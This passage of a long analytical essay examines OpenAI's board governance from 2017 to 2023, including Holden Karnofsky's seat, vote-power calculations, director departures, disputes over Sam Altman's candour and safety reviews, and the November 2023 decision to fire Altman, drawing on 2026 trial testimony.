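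The nonprofit board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

On paper, this made Karnofsky's seat more important, since the board now stood between investors and a technology that OpenAI thought might be extremely valuable. How the voting rule applied to him is less clear. He has said he has a financial interest in OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei, who worked there, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether a spouse's stake counted.

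A director responsible for safety and governance might have asked for safeguards like these. Karnofsky may have helped to design them, but no public evidence connects him with them, and OpenAI's announcement is credited to Brockman and Sutskever. The grant itself may have had a larger effect on the timing of the for-profit. The anonymous EA Forum commenter thought that without it OpenAI would have run short of money earlier and created the for-profit sooner. If so, the grant delayed the for-profit a little, which is not the benefit the foundation had paid for.

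Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. The best account of how the deal affected safety is an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the merge-and-assist clause at the top, and Altman agreed to keep the clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

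This account comes largely from Amodei, who now runs a competitor. If it is right, Altman had agreed to the demand Amodei cared about most, and the contract then let an investor stop OpenAI from meeting it. No public evidence shows what Karnofsky knew about the provision. If he didn't know, a director responsible for safety had missed a major change to OpenAI's safety commitments. If he knew and objected, his objection failed. He could also have known and thought the provision acceptable, since OpenAI needed the money and might never have used the clause.

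### The Amodeis leave

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020. According to Fortune (2025), Dario had been vice-president of research and Daniela vice-president of safety and policy. If Karnofsky still shared the board's oversight of safety, he was helping to oversee the department of his wife, Daniela. This must have given him unusually good information about the department, but it also made him an unusually poor independent judge of it.

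The Amodeis and several colleagues went on to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Before leaving, some of them apparently tried to get the board to push Altman out. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a November 2023 *New York Times* report on the attempt. According to three people familiar with it, the senior scientist who later founded Anthropic went to the board with other researchers, and the group gave up and left when the attempt failed.

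This was the closest thing to a test of the board's power over Altman during Karnofsky's tenure. Senior staff with close ties to the safety community asked the directors to remove Altman while Karnofsky, one of the community's best-known members, was on the board, and Altman stayed. The report doesn't establish whether the directors voted or what Karnofsky thought. He was badly placed to help the staff, because any argument he made against Altman would have looked like taking his wife's side. He would also have needed four other votes on the eight-member board.

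Karnofsky left the board in autumn 2021. Loeber reports that he cited the potential conflict of interest created by his wife's part in starting Anthropic. OpenAI put out no press release at the time, and the exact date is unknown, but his name disappeared from its website between October and November. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had expected unspecified informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's to help the two organisations communicate. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen Anthropic then, but the arrangement depended so much on Karnofsky that a change in his family life could end it.

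### What one vote is worth

One way to measure a seat's formal power is to count how often its vote would change the result. Suppose a motion passes when more than half of all the directors support it, and all directors except the seat's holder vote independently and at random. A director is decisive if the motion passes with his vote and fails without it.

Just after Musk left, the board had four members, and a motion needed three votes. Karnofsky's vote mattered only if exactly two of his three colleagues were in favour, which happens in 3 of the 8 ways they could vote, or 37.5%. By the summer of 2021 the board had nine members, and his vote was decisive only if the other eight split four to four, which happens in 70 of the 256 ways they could vote, or about 27%.

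Karnofsky had the higher figure only briefly. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman joined in March 2018, by Loeber's reckoning, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, joined in April. By March 2019 OpenAI listed eight directors. The ninth was Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, whom OpenAI (2021) appointed in May 2021. His arrival didn't reduce Karnofsky's share of decisive votes, which is 35 of 128 with either eight or nine directors.

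The assumption of random, independent votes is obviously false, and relaxing it changes the result a lot. The middle column of figures below shows the result if the three founders on the board (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) always vote together. The last column shows the result if the founders don't vote as a bloc but Karnofsky can always persuade one colleague to vote with him.

| Directors | All vote independently | Founders vote together | Karnofsky brings one colleague |
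|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (early 2018) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 0 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 8 (2019) | 35 of 128 (27%) | 5 of 32 (16%) | 35 of 64 (55%) |
| 9 (2021) | 70 of 256 (27%) | 5 of 32 (16%) | 70 of 128 (55%) |

The founders had worked together from the start and saw each other every day, so the middle column may be nearer the truth on questions they cared about. Boards also settle many things without a contested vote, and outside directors rely on the chief executive to tell them what needs deciding. A vote matters less if important decisions are made outside the board. The *New Yorker* passages that Mowshowitz quotes describe an informal agreement by which Altman had in effect appointed his own "shadow board", which alarmed the real directors when they later learned of it.

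But a director can do more than vote. Persuading one colleague doubles the odds of being decisive, and Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, far more contact than most outside directors have. Some of his colleagues may have partly agreed with him already. An objection from a respected director can also stop a proposal before it reaches a vote, and nobody outside the board would hear about it.

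A director can also help choose other directors. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who later voted with Toner to fire Altman, joined the board in 2018, while Karnofsky was on it. If he helped recruit her, that would be a substantial effect of the seat, but Loeber could not find a source on how she came to join.

The arithmetic also shows how someone could overrate a seat like this. On a nine-member board that votes at random, one director's vote decides the outcome 27% of the time. In the other 73% of votes, his colleagues decide without him, and half of those go his way. So the board does what he wants in about 64% of votes, more than twice as often as his vote decides the outcome. The gap would be wider on a board whose members mostly agree.

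### How Helen Toner came to join

Helen Toner joined the board in September 2021. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as an expert on AI policy and the director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She had worked for Karnofsky at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy had grown. CSET also had ties to him, because Open Philanthropy had recommended a five-year grant to launch it, the largest of its AI recommendations in 2018.

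The common assumption that Toner inherited a seat belonging to Open Philanthropy is partly well supported. In *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, a *Financial Times* profile based on an interview with Toner, Murgia (2024) reports that Karnofsky was stepping down, was looking for a replacement and invited her to join. Loeber had already guessed this from Karnofsky and Toner's shared past and the timing when he wrote his timeline the day after Altman's firing.

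The idea that Open Philanthropy had a right to fill the seat is conjecture. Loeber thought Karnofsky's place "appeared to be permanent" and called Toner's "bought-and-paid-for". One of his readers replied that the deal covered only three years, so Karnofsky could nominate a successor but not impose one. Karnofsky has since described the seat as lasting "a few years", which fits the reader's view better. He stayed about a year and a half after the grant's three years ended, which could mean either that the seat was his to keep or that the other directors were happy to have him.

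Toner's account suggests that OpenAI had a real say in who filled the seat. She told Murgia that the board was "filtering heavily" for someone agreeable and practical who would not cause too much trouble. The board would have had little reason to do this if Open Philanthropy could appoint whomever it liked. Most likely Karnofsky proposed a candidate whom the other directors found acceptable.

A contractual right to a seat would have given the community more power than a suggestion that depended on goodwill, because the right would have survived a falling-out with Altman. Either way, Toner would probably not have become a director if Karnofsky hadn't been one, and she later voted to remove Altman.

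### Was anyone overconfident?

There is less evidence of overconfidence in these years than in 2017. In public, Karnofsky talked about encouraging OpenAI, and he claimed no results from the seat in the foundation's 2017 and 2018 reviews. The most confident belief on record is that the board would have real power to hold the company to account. Toner asked around about this before accepting her seat, and people close to the company convinced her that it was true. They were right about the board's formal authority, but they had much weaker grounds for thinking it could use that authority against Altman, particularly if they knew about the earlier attempt to remove him. After joining, Toner found something more like the board of a young start-up, "where you're just there to help out" and do what the chief executive thinks is right.

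By then there had been clear warnings. Microsoft had obtained a veto over the Charter's boldest promise, and senior staff had appealed to the board and lost. Karnofsky must have known at least that his wife and brother-in-law had left unhappy. He still thought the seat worth passing on. This could mean that he discounted the warnings, but someone with quite a low opinion of the seat's power could sensibly have done the same, because a board seat takes little effort to keep and might matter a great deal one day.

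He also prepared for his departure better than one might expect, by finding a successor who knew the subject and shared many of his concerns. There is no sign that he or the foundation tried to secure a lasting right to the seat or a say in who filled the other seats. They may have tried and failed, or judged that asking would use up the goodwill they relied on.

By 2021, not all safety advocates believed they could steer OpenAI from within. The staff who founded Anthropic had tried, with better access than any outside director, and had given up. They still wanted to make AI safer from inside a leading company, but now they wanted to run the company themselves.

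## The board before the firing: vacancies and missing information, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI had nine directors after Toner replaced Karnofsky in autumn 2021. By July 2023 it had six, and they could not agree on anyone to add. Some of them had also stopped trusting what Altman told them. Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two directors with ties to the AI safety community, knew about both problems before they voted to fire him, so they are unlikely to have felt invulnerable on the board.

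Much of the evidence is sworn testimony from the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Musk's lawyers were trying to make Altman look dishonest, and Toner and McCauley had reason to justify firing him. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, so it did not settle whose account of the board was right. Toner and McCauley's account is therefore most convincing where witnesses with other loyalties support it.

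### Three departures

Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn left first. He announced in March 2023 that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot. Loeber dates the actual exit to January, based on Hoffman's LinkedIn profile. Hoffman did not want to go, but Altman insisted that he leave, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023).

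*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes private messages from October 2022 that were unsealed as evidence in the lawsuit. Sutskever felt "betrayed" that Reid Hoffman had started a direct competitor. Altman thought Hoffman was "generally a good board member" who had supported OpenAI when nobody else would and had helped secure the first Microsoft deal. But he also thought Hoffman had been careless because he liked being able to call himself a co-founder.

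Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, resigned from the board on 23 March. She and Musk had twins in 2021. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that she told Altman and Brockman who the father was in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish it, and that the board decided she could stay. Altman testified that keeping her was "a close call" and that he did it partly to stay on friendly terms with Musk, according to The Verge's live blog of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). She left at about the time Musk started a competitor, xAI. Wang says she left after its launch, while Altman said she left shortly before it was announced. They could both be right if Musk started the company before announcing it.

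Will Hurd, the former Republican congressman, resigned in July to run for president. He had little choice, since American law bars charities like the OpenAI nonprofit from taking part in election campaigns. He dropped out of the race in October but did not return to the board. In extracts of her testimony that Heath published, Toner said that Altman had wanted to give Hurd's campaign several hundred thousand dollars of his own money while still expecting Hurd to return as a director. She, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo of Quora told Altman that this would be very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea.

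The AI safety community did not lose a seat in 2023, because none of the three directors who left belonged to it. But all three were from outside OpenAI's management, so their departures left fewer outsiders to check the founders.

### The deadlock over new directors

The remaining directors vetted four candidates for one of the empty seats but could not agree on any, according to the *New York Times* report that Willison highlighted. Heath names four safety researchers the board considered, though they may not be the same four: Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy.

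Toner testified that Altman stalled on adding a safety expert and mostly proposed people with more of a "commercial startup background". One of his suggestions was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. D'Angelo interviewed Taylor, and McCauley recalled that Taylor had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict.

Toner blamed Altman for much of the deadlock, but she and her allies didn't accept his candidates either. Semafor reported that he had been trying to add directors for months. He also had a respectable reason to resist adding another safety researcher. Toner and McCauley both already sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought this made their votes too predictable. Christiano and Cotra also had ties to Open Philanthropy.

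The vacancies changed what each side could do. In the table below, a motion again needs votes from more than half of all directors, and everyone except the three founders counts as an outsider. The last column shows whether the four directors who fired Altman (Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) had enough votes to do so on their own.

| Directors in 2023 | Votes needed | Could the outsiders outvote all three founders? | Could the four fire Altman? |
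|---|---|---|---|
| 9, before Reid Hoffman left | 5 | Yes, with one vote to spare | No |
| 8, after he left | 5 | Only if all five agreed | No |
| 7, after Zilis left | 4 | Only if all four agreed | Yes |
| 6, after Hurd left | 4 | No | Yes |

The shrinking board therefore made the outsiders weaker against a united group of founders, but much stronger if one founder changed sides. The outsiders held three of the six seats, so they could block any proposal but needed a founder's vote to pass one. Altman had the same problem, because the founders also had only three votes. This deadlock is probably why the search for new directors stalled, and it meant that Sutskever could give the outsiders a majority at any time.

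Loeber suggested that the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. It would have taken two more opposing votes to block it, because four directors supported it and four is a majority of seven. But a single experienced colleague might have talked the others out of it, and Semafor thought Reid Hoffman had the stature to do so.

Nobody seems to have planned this. The outsiders could not have known in July that Sutskever would turn against Altman in the autumn, and they had been trying to expand the board. Altman had insisted on Reid Hoffman's departure and contributed to the deadlock, so he was at least as responsible as they were for the small board that later fired him.

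### What Altman did not tell them

A board oversees the people who run an organisation, and one of its main tasks is to choose and judge the chief executive. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to the jury as an expert witness for Musk, paid $1,500 an hour. But directors get most of their information from the person they are supposed to judge. OpenAI's outside directors were unpaid and had careers elsewhere, so they depended on their chief executive even more than most directors do.

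Employees could have told the directors more, but Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) quotes a person familiar with the directors' thinking who said that staff approached the board warily because they feared what might happen if Altman found out. Several people familiar with the directors' views said the directors worried that they could not supervise Altman without a clear picture from him.

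The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge live blog, 2026). She had given the same account of learning about it on Twitter on a podcast two years earlier (Fortune, 2024).

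Zilis supported her, testifying that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without communicating with them, and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. Zilis was close to Musk, so she was hardly neutral, but she also considered Altman a friend and sent him a kind message after the board fired him.

The OpenAI board's purpose was to put the mission ahead of profit, and the directors could not consider whether a release served the mission if they learned about it along with the public. It would not be strange for managers at an ordinary company to launch a product without telling the directors, but "the OpenAI board was not a normal board", as Toner said on the podcast, which Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* transcribed. The technology itself can't have been a complete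 surprise, since OpenAI had shown the board GPT-4, a more powerful model, that summer.

The directors learned about the OpenAI startup fund by accident too. The fund invested in young companies, and OpenAI gave those companies some of its engineers' time. Toner testified that D'Angelo was at a dinner where investors and founders asked him how the fund worked and whether it was fair to OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, and in the exchange that followed the directors discovered that Altman owned the fund. They had regarded Altman as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

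Altman told the jury that he had never received money from the fund, as Lopatto and Field report. He said he had temporarily served as general partner because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced tax problems. That reasonably answers a suspicion that he was enriching himself, but it does not explain why the board had to find out from a dinner conversation.

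Altman and Brockman did disclose a different conflict of interest. Both had invested in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, when OpenAI considered a large deal to buy energy from it. They told the board before it decided, and they did not vote. Zilis still thought the deal was "super out of left field".

Altman was secretive, but the board may also have asked too few questions. Toner said that D'Angelo began to take his duties more seriously only after seeing GPT-4 in 2022, four years after he joined. Zilis voted for the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and received broader rights to OpenAI's technology. Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up a lot of value without properly assessing what it got in return, although he relied on facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume.

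### The safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that three disputes over its reviews were among her reasons for firing Altman.

In one case, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the reporter Keach Hagey's account, dates this statement to winter 2022. McCauley's answer implies that the directors did not believe all three approvals were real. In another case, a test version of GPT-4 went out in India without a review, and Altman did not tell the directors.

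The dispute with the strongest evidence concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. McCauley said the directors saw screenshots relating to Altman's claim that OpenAI's legal department had told him the model didn't need a review. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. Murati had wanted Altman back after the firing and criticised how the board had handled it, so she had no obvious reason to help the former directors.

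None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Toner called model-making "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said there was no clear-cut way to test for safety. She thought the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Schizer argued that directors should not tolerate a false claim about a review even if the model turned out to be safe. He seems right, because a board that can't judge a model for itself needs at least to know whether anyone has checked it.

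McCauley described the relationship more broadly. When she joined in 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure, which she thought could withstand pressure from investors. By 2023, according to The Mendocino Voice, she saw "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour, along with lies and resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

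Altman's replies have been more general. He told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley defended the firing in *The Economist*, as The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported. Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, replied that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI.

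### Two attempts to remove a director

In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo should leave. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe, which gave users access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised because the directors had recently agreed that close involvement with a company training its own advanced language models was an unacceptable conflict, and Quora was not training any. When she pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was confusing staff.

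Toner persuaded Altman by phone to talk to D'Angelo before going further. She later learned that Altman had not tried to solve the problem Brockman described and had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to get rid of a director who had become more active. That is her interpretation, and others had doubts about Poe. Loeber, who had no part in the quarrel, thought D'Angelo's conflict of interest was more direct than Reid Hoffman's and that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe.

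Altman next criticised Toner over a paper she had written with colleagues. "Decoding Intentions", published in October 2023 by CSET, the Georgetown centre where she worked, discusses how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. Altman complained that it seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. According to the *New York Times* report, he told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

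Altman had a point, since regulators might well take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper trouble, and many chief executives would be angry to find it in print. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Bloomberg News reported that she emailed the other directors about it only after Altman objected. She may not have expected a fight, which would suggest that she thought her board seat was safer than it was. She may also simply have seen the paper as part of her ordinary job.

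Altman then spoke to other directors about removing Helen Toner. People familiar with these conversations told Bloomberg that he misrepresented the directors' views to one another, telling some that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley disputed this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection", but Bloomberg also reported that Altman had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views.

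The vote count helps to explain why McCauley's opinion mattered. If removing Toner needed four of the six votes, Altman needed one outsider's vote in addition to the three founders' votes. Sutskever had taken part in discussions about whether Toner should go, so a director who believed that McCauley agreed could have thought the matter was settled. With Toner gone, the founders would have had three votes on a board of five, and the outsiders could no longer have blocked them. The same would have been true by July if D'Angelo had left in April and nobody had filled the empty seats.

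### The agreements Karnofsky did not know about

Former employees can also provide information about a company, if they are free to talk. In 2022 someone asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a former employer. He replied, "I don't know whether OpenAI uses nondisparagement agreements; I haven't signed one."

In May 2024, after an investigation by the news site Vox, OpenAI backed away from agreements it had required departing employees to sign, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

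Karnofsky had spent more than four years on the board with special responsibility for safety and governance, yet he could not say whether former staff were free to criticise the company. His answer should not be given too much weight, because he had already left the board, directors do not normally read exit paperwork, and he admitted that he did not know. He could have asked Toner or his friends who had worked there, but whether he did is not public. If he didn't, the episode suggests that he lacked curiosity more than that he overrated his own power.

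### How weak did the directors think they were?

What the directors did at the time is better evidence of their concerns than what they said in 2026, because witnesses who lost a power struggle may remember being more worried than they were. The directors knew they kept meeting resistance. They objected to the Hurd donation because they thought it threatened the board's independence, and they tried to add a safety expert but failed. Toner had to talk Altman out of removing D'Angelo, and six months later Altman was trying to remove her.

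They also won some of these disputes. Altman gave up the donation, D'Angelo kept his seat, and the board did find out who owned the startup fund. A director could reasonably conclude that the board still had some leverage when its members stuck together. But most of these successes involved stopping Altman from doing something, which gave the directors little evidence that they could make OpenAI do something its leaders opposed.

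Toner said it was clear to all the directors who had decided to replace Altman that he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board if he had any inkling of their plans, according to *OpenAI: Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*. If they believed he could stop them from firing him given any warning, they did not have much confidence in their everyday authority over him.

This is good evidence against an illusion of invulnerability about the board's position in 2023, but weaker evidence about the firing itself. The directors had learned to distrust what Altman told them, but their quarrels with him had taken place almost entirely inside the boardroom. They had never had to find out whether OpenAI's staff and investors would accept a decision that Altman opposed.

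## The decision to fire Sam Altman

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) names the four as Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. They announced the decision the next day. They had the legal right to fire Altman and fairly good grounds for distrusting him. But they had done little to make sure the company would accept the decision, and at least one of them did not expect the staff to mind much.

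### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition in October 2025, he said "planning" was the wrong word, because he hadn't considered removing Altman feasible while most of the directors were friendly with him. That changed when three directors left the board in 2023. The radio station 97.9 WEVE reported from the trial that Sutskever had also discussed the idea with Murati "for a long time".

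That autumn Sutskever took his concerns to the outside directors. Toner testified that this was the starting point for the decision, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever was not a natural ally of hers. He seldom dealt with her or McCauley in 2023, thought Toner's CSET paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate", and had at one point supported removing her from the board.

The outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to back up what he was telling them. He thought the request probably came from D'Angelo. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, and sent a similar memo about Brockman. He thought the board should fire Altman.

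Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had been complaining to Altman since at least September 2022, when she wrote to him that "constant panic" over projects, people and goals was causing chaos. She also asked him then to bring his concerns about her work directly to her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Field reports that she called her concerns "completely management related".

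### How good was the evidence?

Some of the evidence was first-hand. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati spoke to the directors, and Toner said those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. The outside directors also had their own experience to draw on, including the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund, and McCauley knew first-hand whether she had said that Toner should leave the board.

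Other parts of Sutskever's memo were weaker. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had apparently heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also relied on Murati for the claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and did not ask Brockman about it. Altman was also accused of excusing the model GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review and of misreporting the lawyer Jason Kwon's opinion on the matter. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

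Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other employees. He testified that he never discussed following up on this suggestion with the other directors and didn't know whether anyone had done so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo himself, he replied, "It didn't occur to me."

Sutskever did not retract the charges. He said he had learned no new facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, only "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". In 2025 he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some reason to play down his case against Altman. That makes his refusal to withdraw it more credible and his criticism of the directors' methods slightly less credible.

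The evidence was probably good enough for the directors to conclude that they could no longer trust Altman. A board can lose confidence in a chief executive on less evidence than a court would require, and the directors had experienced several of the incidents themselves. But the evidence was unlikely to persuade anyone who liked and trusted Altman. Much of it depended on one executive who had not agreed to defend it in public, and the directors had not checked it by asking Altman for his side.

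### The reasons they gave under oath

Toner told the court that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Her list, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, included Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and the complaints of two members of his own management team.

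McCauley described similar problems, which she called "buckets of concerns", according to Piedmont Exedra. She had heard that others at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty, and she feared that it was becoming part of the company's culture. She also spoke of "crisis events" occurring every few months, according to a trial report on Sarkari Forms.

She also agreed with a lawyer's list, which Heath published, of six incidents behind the firing. The incidents came from the earlier disputes over safety reviews, new directors, ChatGPT and Toner's seat. In five of them, the complaint was that Altman had misled the board or kept it uninformed. The exception was the deadlock over a safety expert.

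None of the directors who testified named a particular product or a dangerous discovery as the cause, which differs from what many people guessed at the time. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* suggested that the board might have objected to Altman's pursuit of new products with too little concern for safety. Safety mattered to the directors mostly as a reason to care about honesty. McCauley worried about weak oversight at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher. Robertson and colleagues report that Sutskever told the court Altman's behaviour destroyed trust and productivity and made it harder to create safe AGI.

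A pattern of incidents is a good reason to fire someone, but it's hard to explain quickly. Each incident looks fairly small, and Altman could offer innocent explanations for some of them. He later said, for example, that he held the startup fund because of a tax problem. The directors found the incidents convincing because they had seen so many. Anyone who heard about only one or two would probably wonder why the board hadn't just talked to him.

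### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove board members. AIPressRoom says the initial bylaws allowed this at any time, without notice, and with or without cause. The board had six directors, so a majority was four. Altman would not have voted to fire himself, and Brockman was his closest ally, so the plan needed all four other directors.

A group like this is fragile even if each member is quite reliable. If each of the four had a 90% chance of staying firm until the vote, independently of the others, the chance that all four would stay firm would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 95% each, it would be only 81%. And the four were not independent, since Altman had a good chance of changing Sutskever's mind if he found out about the plan, and the other three could have done nothing without Sutskever.

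The position changed as soon as they had voted, because the majority removed both Altman and Brockman from the board.

| | Directors | Votes needed | How many of the four could change sides without ending the majority? | How many of the four would have to change sides to bring Altman back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 6 | 4 | None | Not applicable |
| If they had removed only Altman from the board | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2, with Brockman's vote |
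| After they removed Altman and Brockman | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

So on paper, the directors were much safer after the vote than before it. If Sutskever changed his mind, the other three would still have a majority. Removing Brockman also meant that Altman had to win over three directors instead of two. The plan would have been well designed if the only danger had been the board reversing its decision.

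### What the directors prepared

The directors had done more to win the vote than to manage its aftermath. In testimony that Robertson and colleagues followed, Toner confirmed that the directors had skipped several of the steps listed below. The last column shows which steps would have required telling more people about the secret plan.

| Step | What the directors did | Would it have widened the secret? |
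|---|---|---|
| Secure the votes | All four signed on 16 November | No |
| Choose an interim chief executive | Named Murati | Yes, by one person |
| Find a permanent successor | Announced that a search was starting | Yes |
| Hear Altman's and Brockman's side | Did not ask them | Yes |
| Check personnel files | Did not pull them | Probably |
| Consult Microsoft, other investors or customers | Did not consult them | Yes |
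| Take legal advice | Unclear | Yes, but lawyers have to keep secrets |
| Explain the reasons to staff and the public | Published a short statement without examples | No |
| Plan for resignations | No sign of a plan | No |

In its statement, the board blamed Altman for being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever testified that the directors chose those words carefully, which is consistent with their having taken legal advice but doesn't prove it. The phrase accurately summarized what the directors later said under oath, but it was so vague that readers could imagine almost anything, including a crime.

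The directors also wrote that they had followed a "deliberative review process", which was a generous description. They had discussed the matter and read a long memo, but they had not heard Altman's side or, as far as Sutskever knew, spoken to most of the witnesses he had suggested. Sutskever later called the process "rushed".

The directors gave Altman no more explanation than they gave the public. He testified that they told him he had not been consistently candid and would not go into why. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not get details either, although his company had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. He told the court that the board seemed to him like "amateur city".

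Robertson and colleagues report that Murati complained the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about the firing. She was awkwardly placed to make this complaint, because she had supplied much of the evidence and could have told her colleagues so. But she was right about the process, and Toner's own testimony about what the directors left out supports her.

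According to Field, Murati had said she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati had failed to see that her own support was what would legitimise it. As Toner put it, Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner may well be right, but the directors had relied heavily on Murati without making sure that she would defend the decision to the staff. This may have been the most damaging gap in their preparations, because she was one of the few people who could have told employees from experience that the complaints were real.

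### Why they were secretive and in a hurry

The directors kept the plan secret because they thought Altman would stop it. Sutskever did not send him the memo because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner expected the same. They had good reason to, since Altman needed to win back only one of the four directors to keep his job, and he would then have known who had tried to remove him.

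Waiting for more evidence would also have been risky for the four directors. If Altman had got Toner off the board, the other three could still have fired him, but only if Sutskever did not waver and Altman did not fill the empty seat first.

Sutskever gave a less flattering explanation for the haste, testifying that it was "because the board was inexperienced" in board matters. He was one of the people who hurried, and he was answering a question from OpenAI's lawyer. The two explanations are compatible, because people who have never removed a powerful chief executive may be right that they need to act quickly and still not know what to prepare.

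The need for secrecy excuses some of the omissions. The directors could hardly have consulted Microsoft without a serious risk that Altman would hear of it, or asked Altman for his side and expected him to wait quietly for their decision.

Secrecy is a much worse excuse for the board's thin explanation. The four board members who already knew of the plan could have written a fuller statement, a list of examples for senior staff and answers to obvious questions without telling anyone else. They could also have decided who would call Nadella on the Friday and what to tell him. Perhaps they wanted to protect Murati as a source, or feared that Altman would sue. Either would be a reason to leave some things out, but also a reason to doubt that the board could win the argument without making its full case.

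### What did the four expect to happen?

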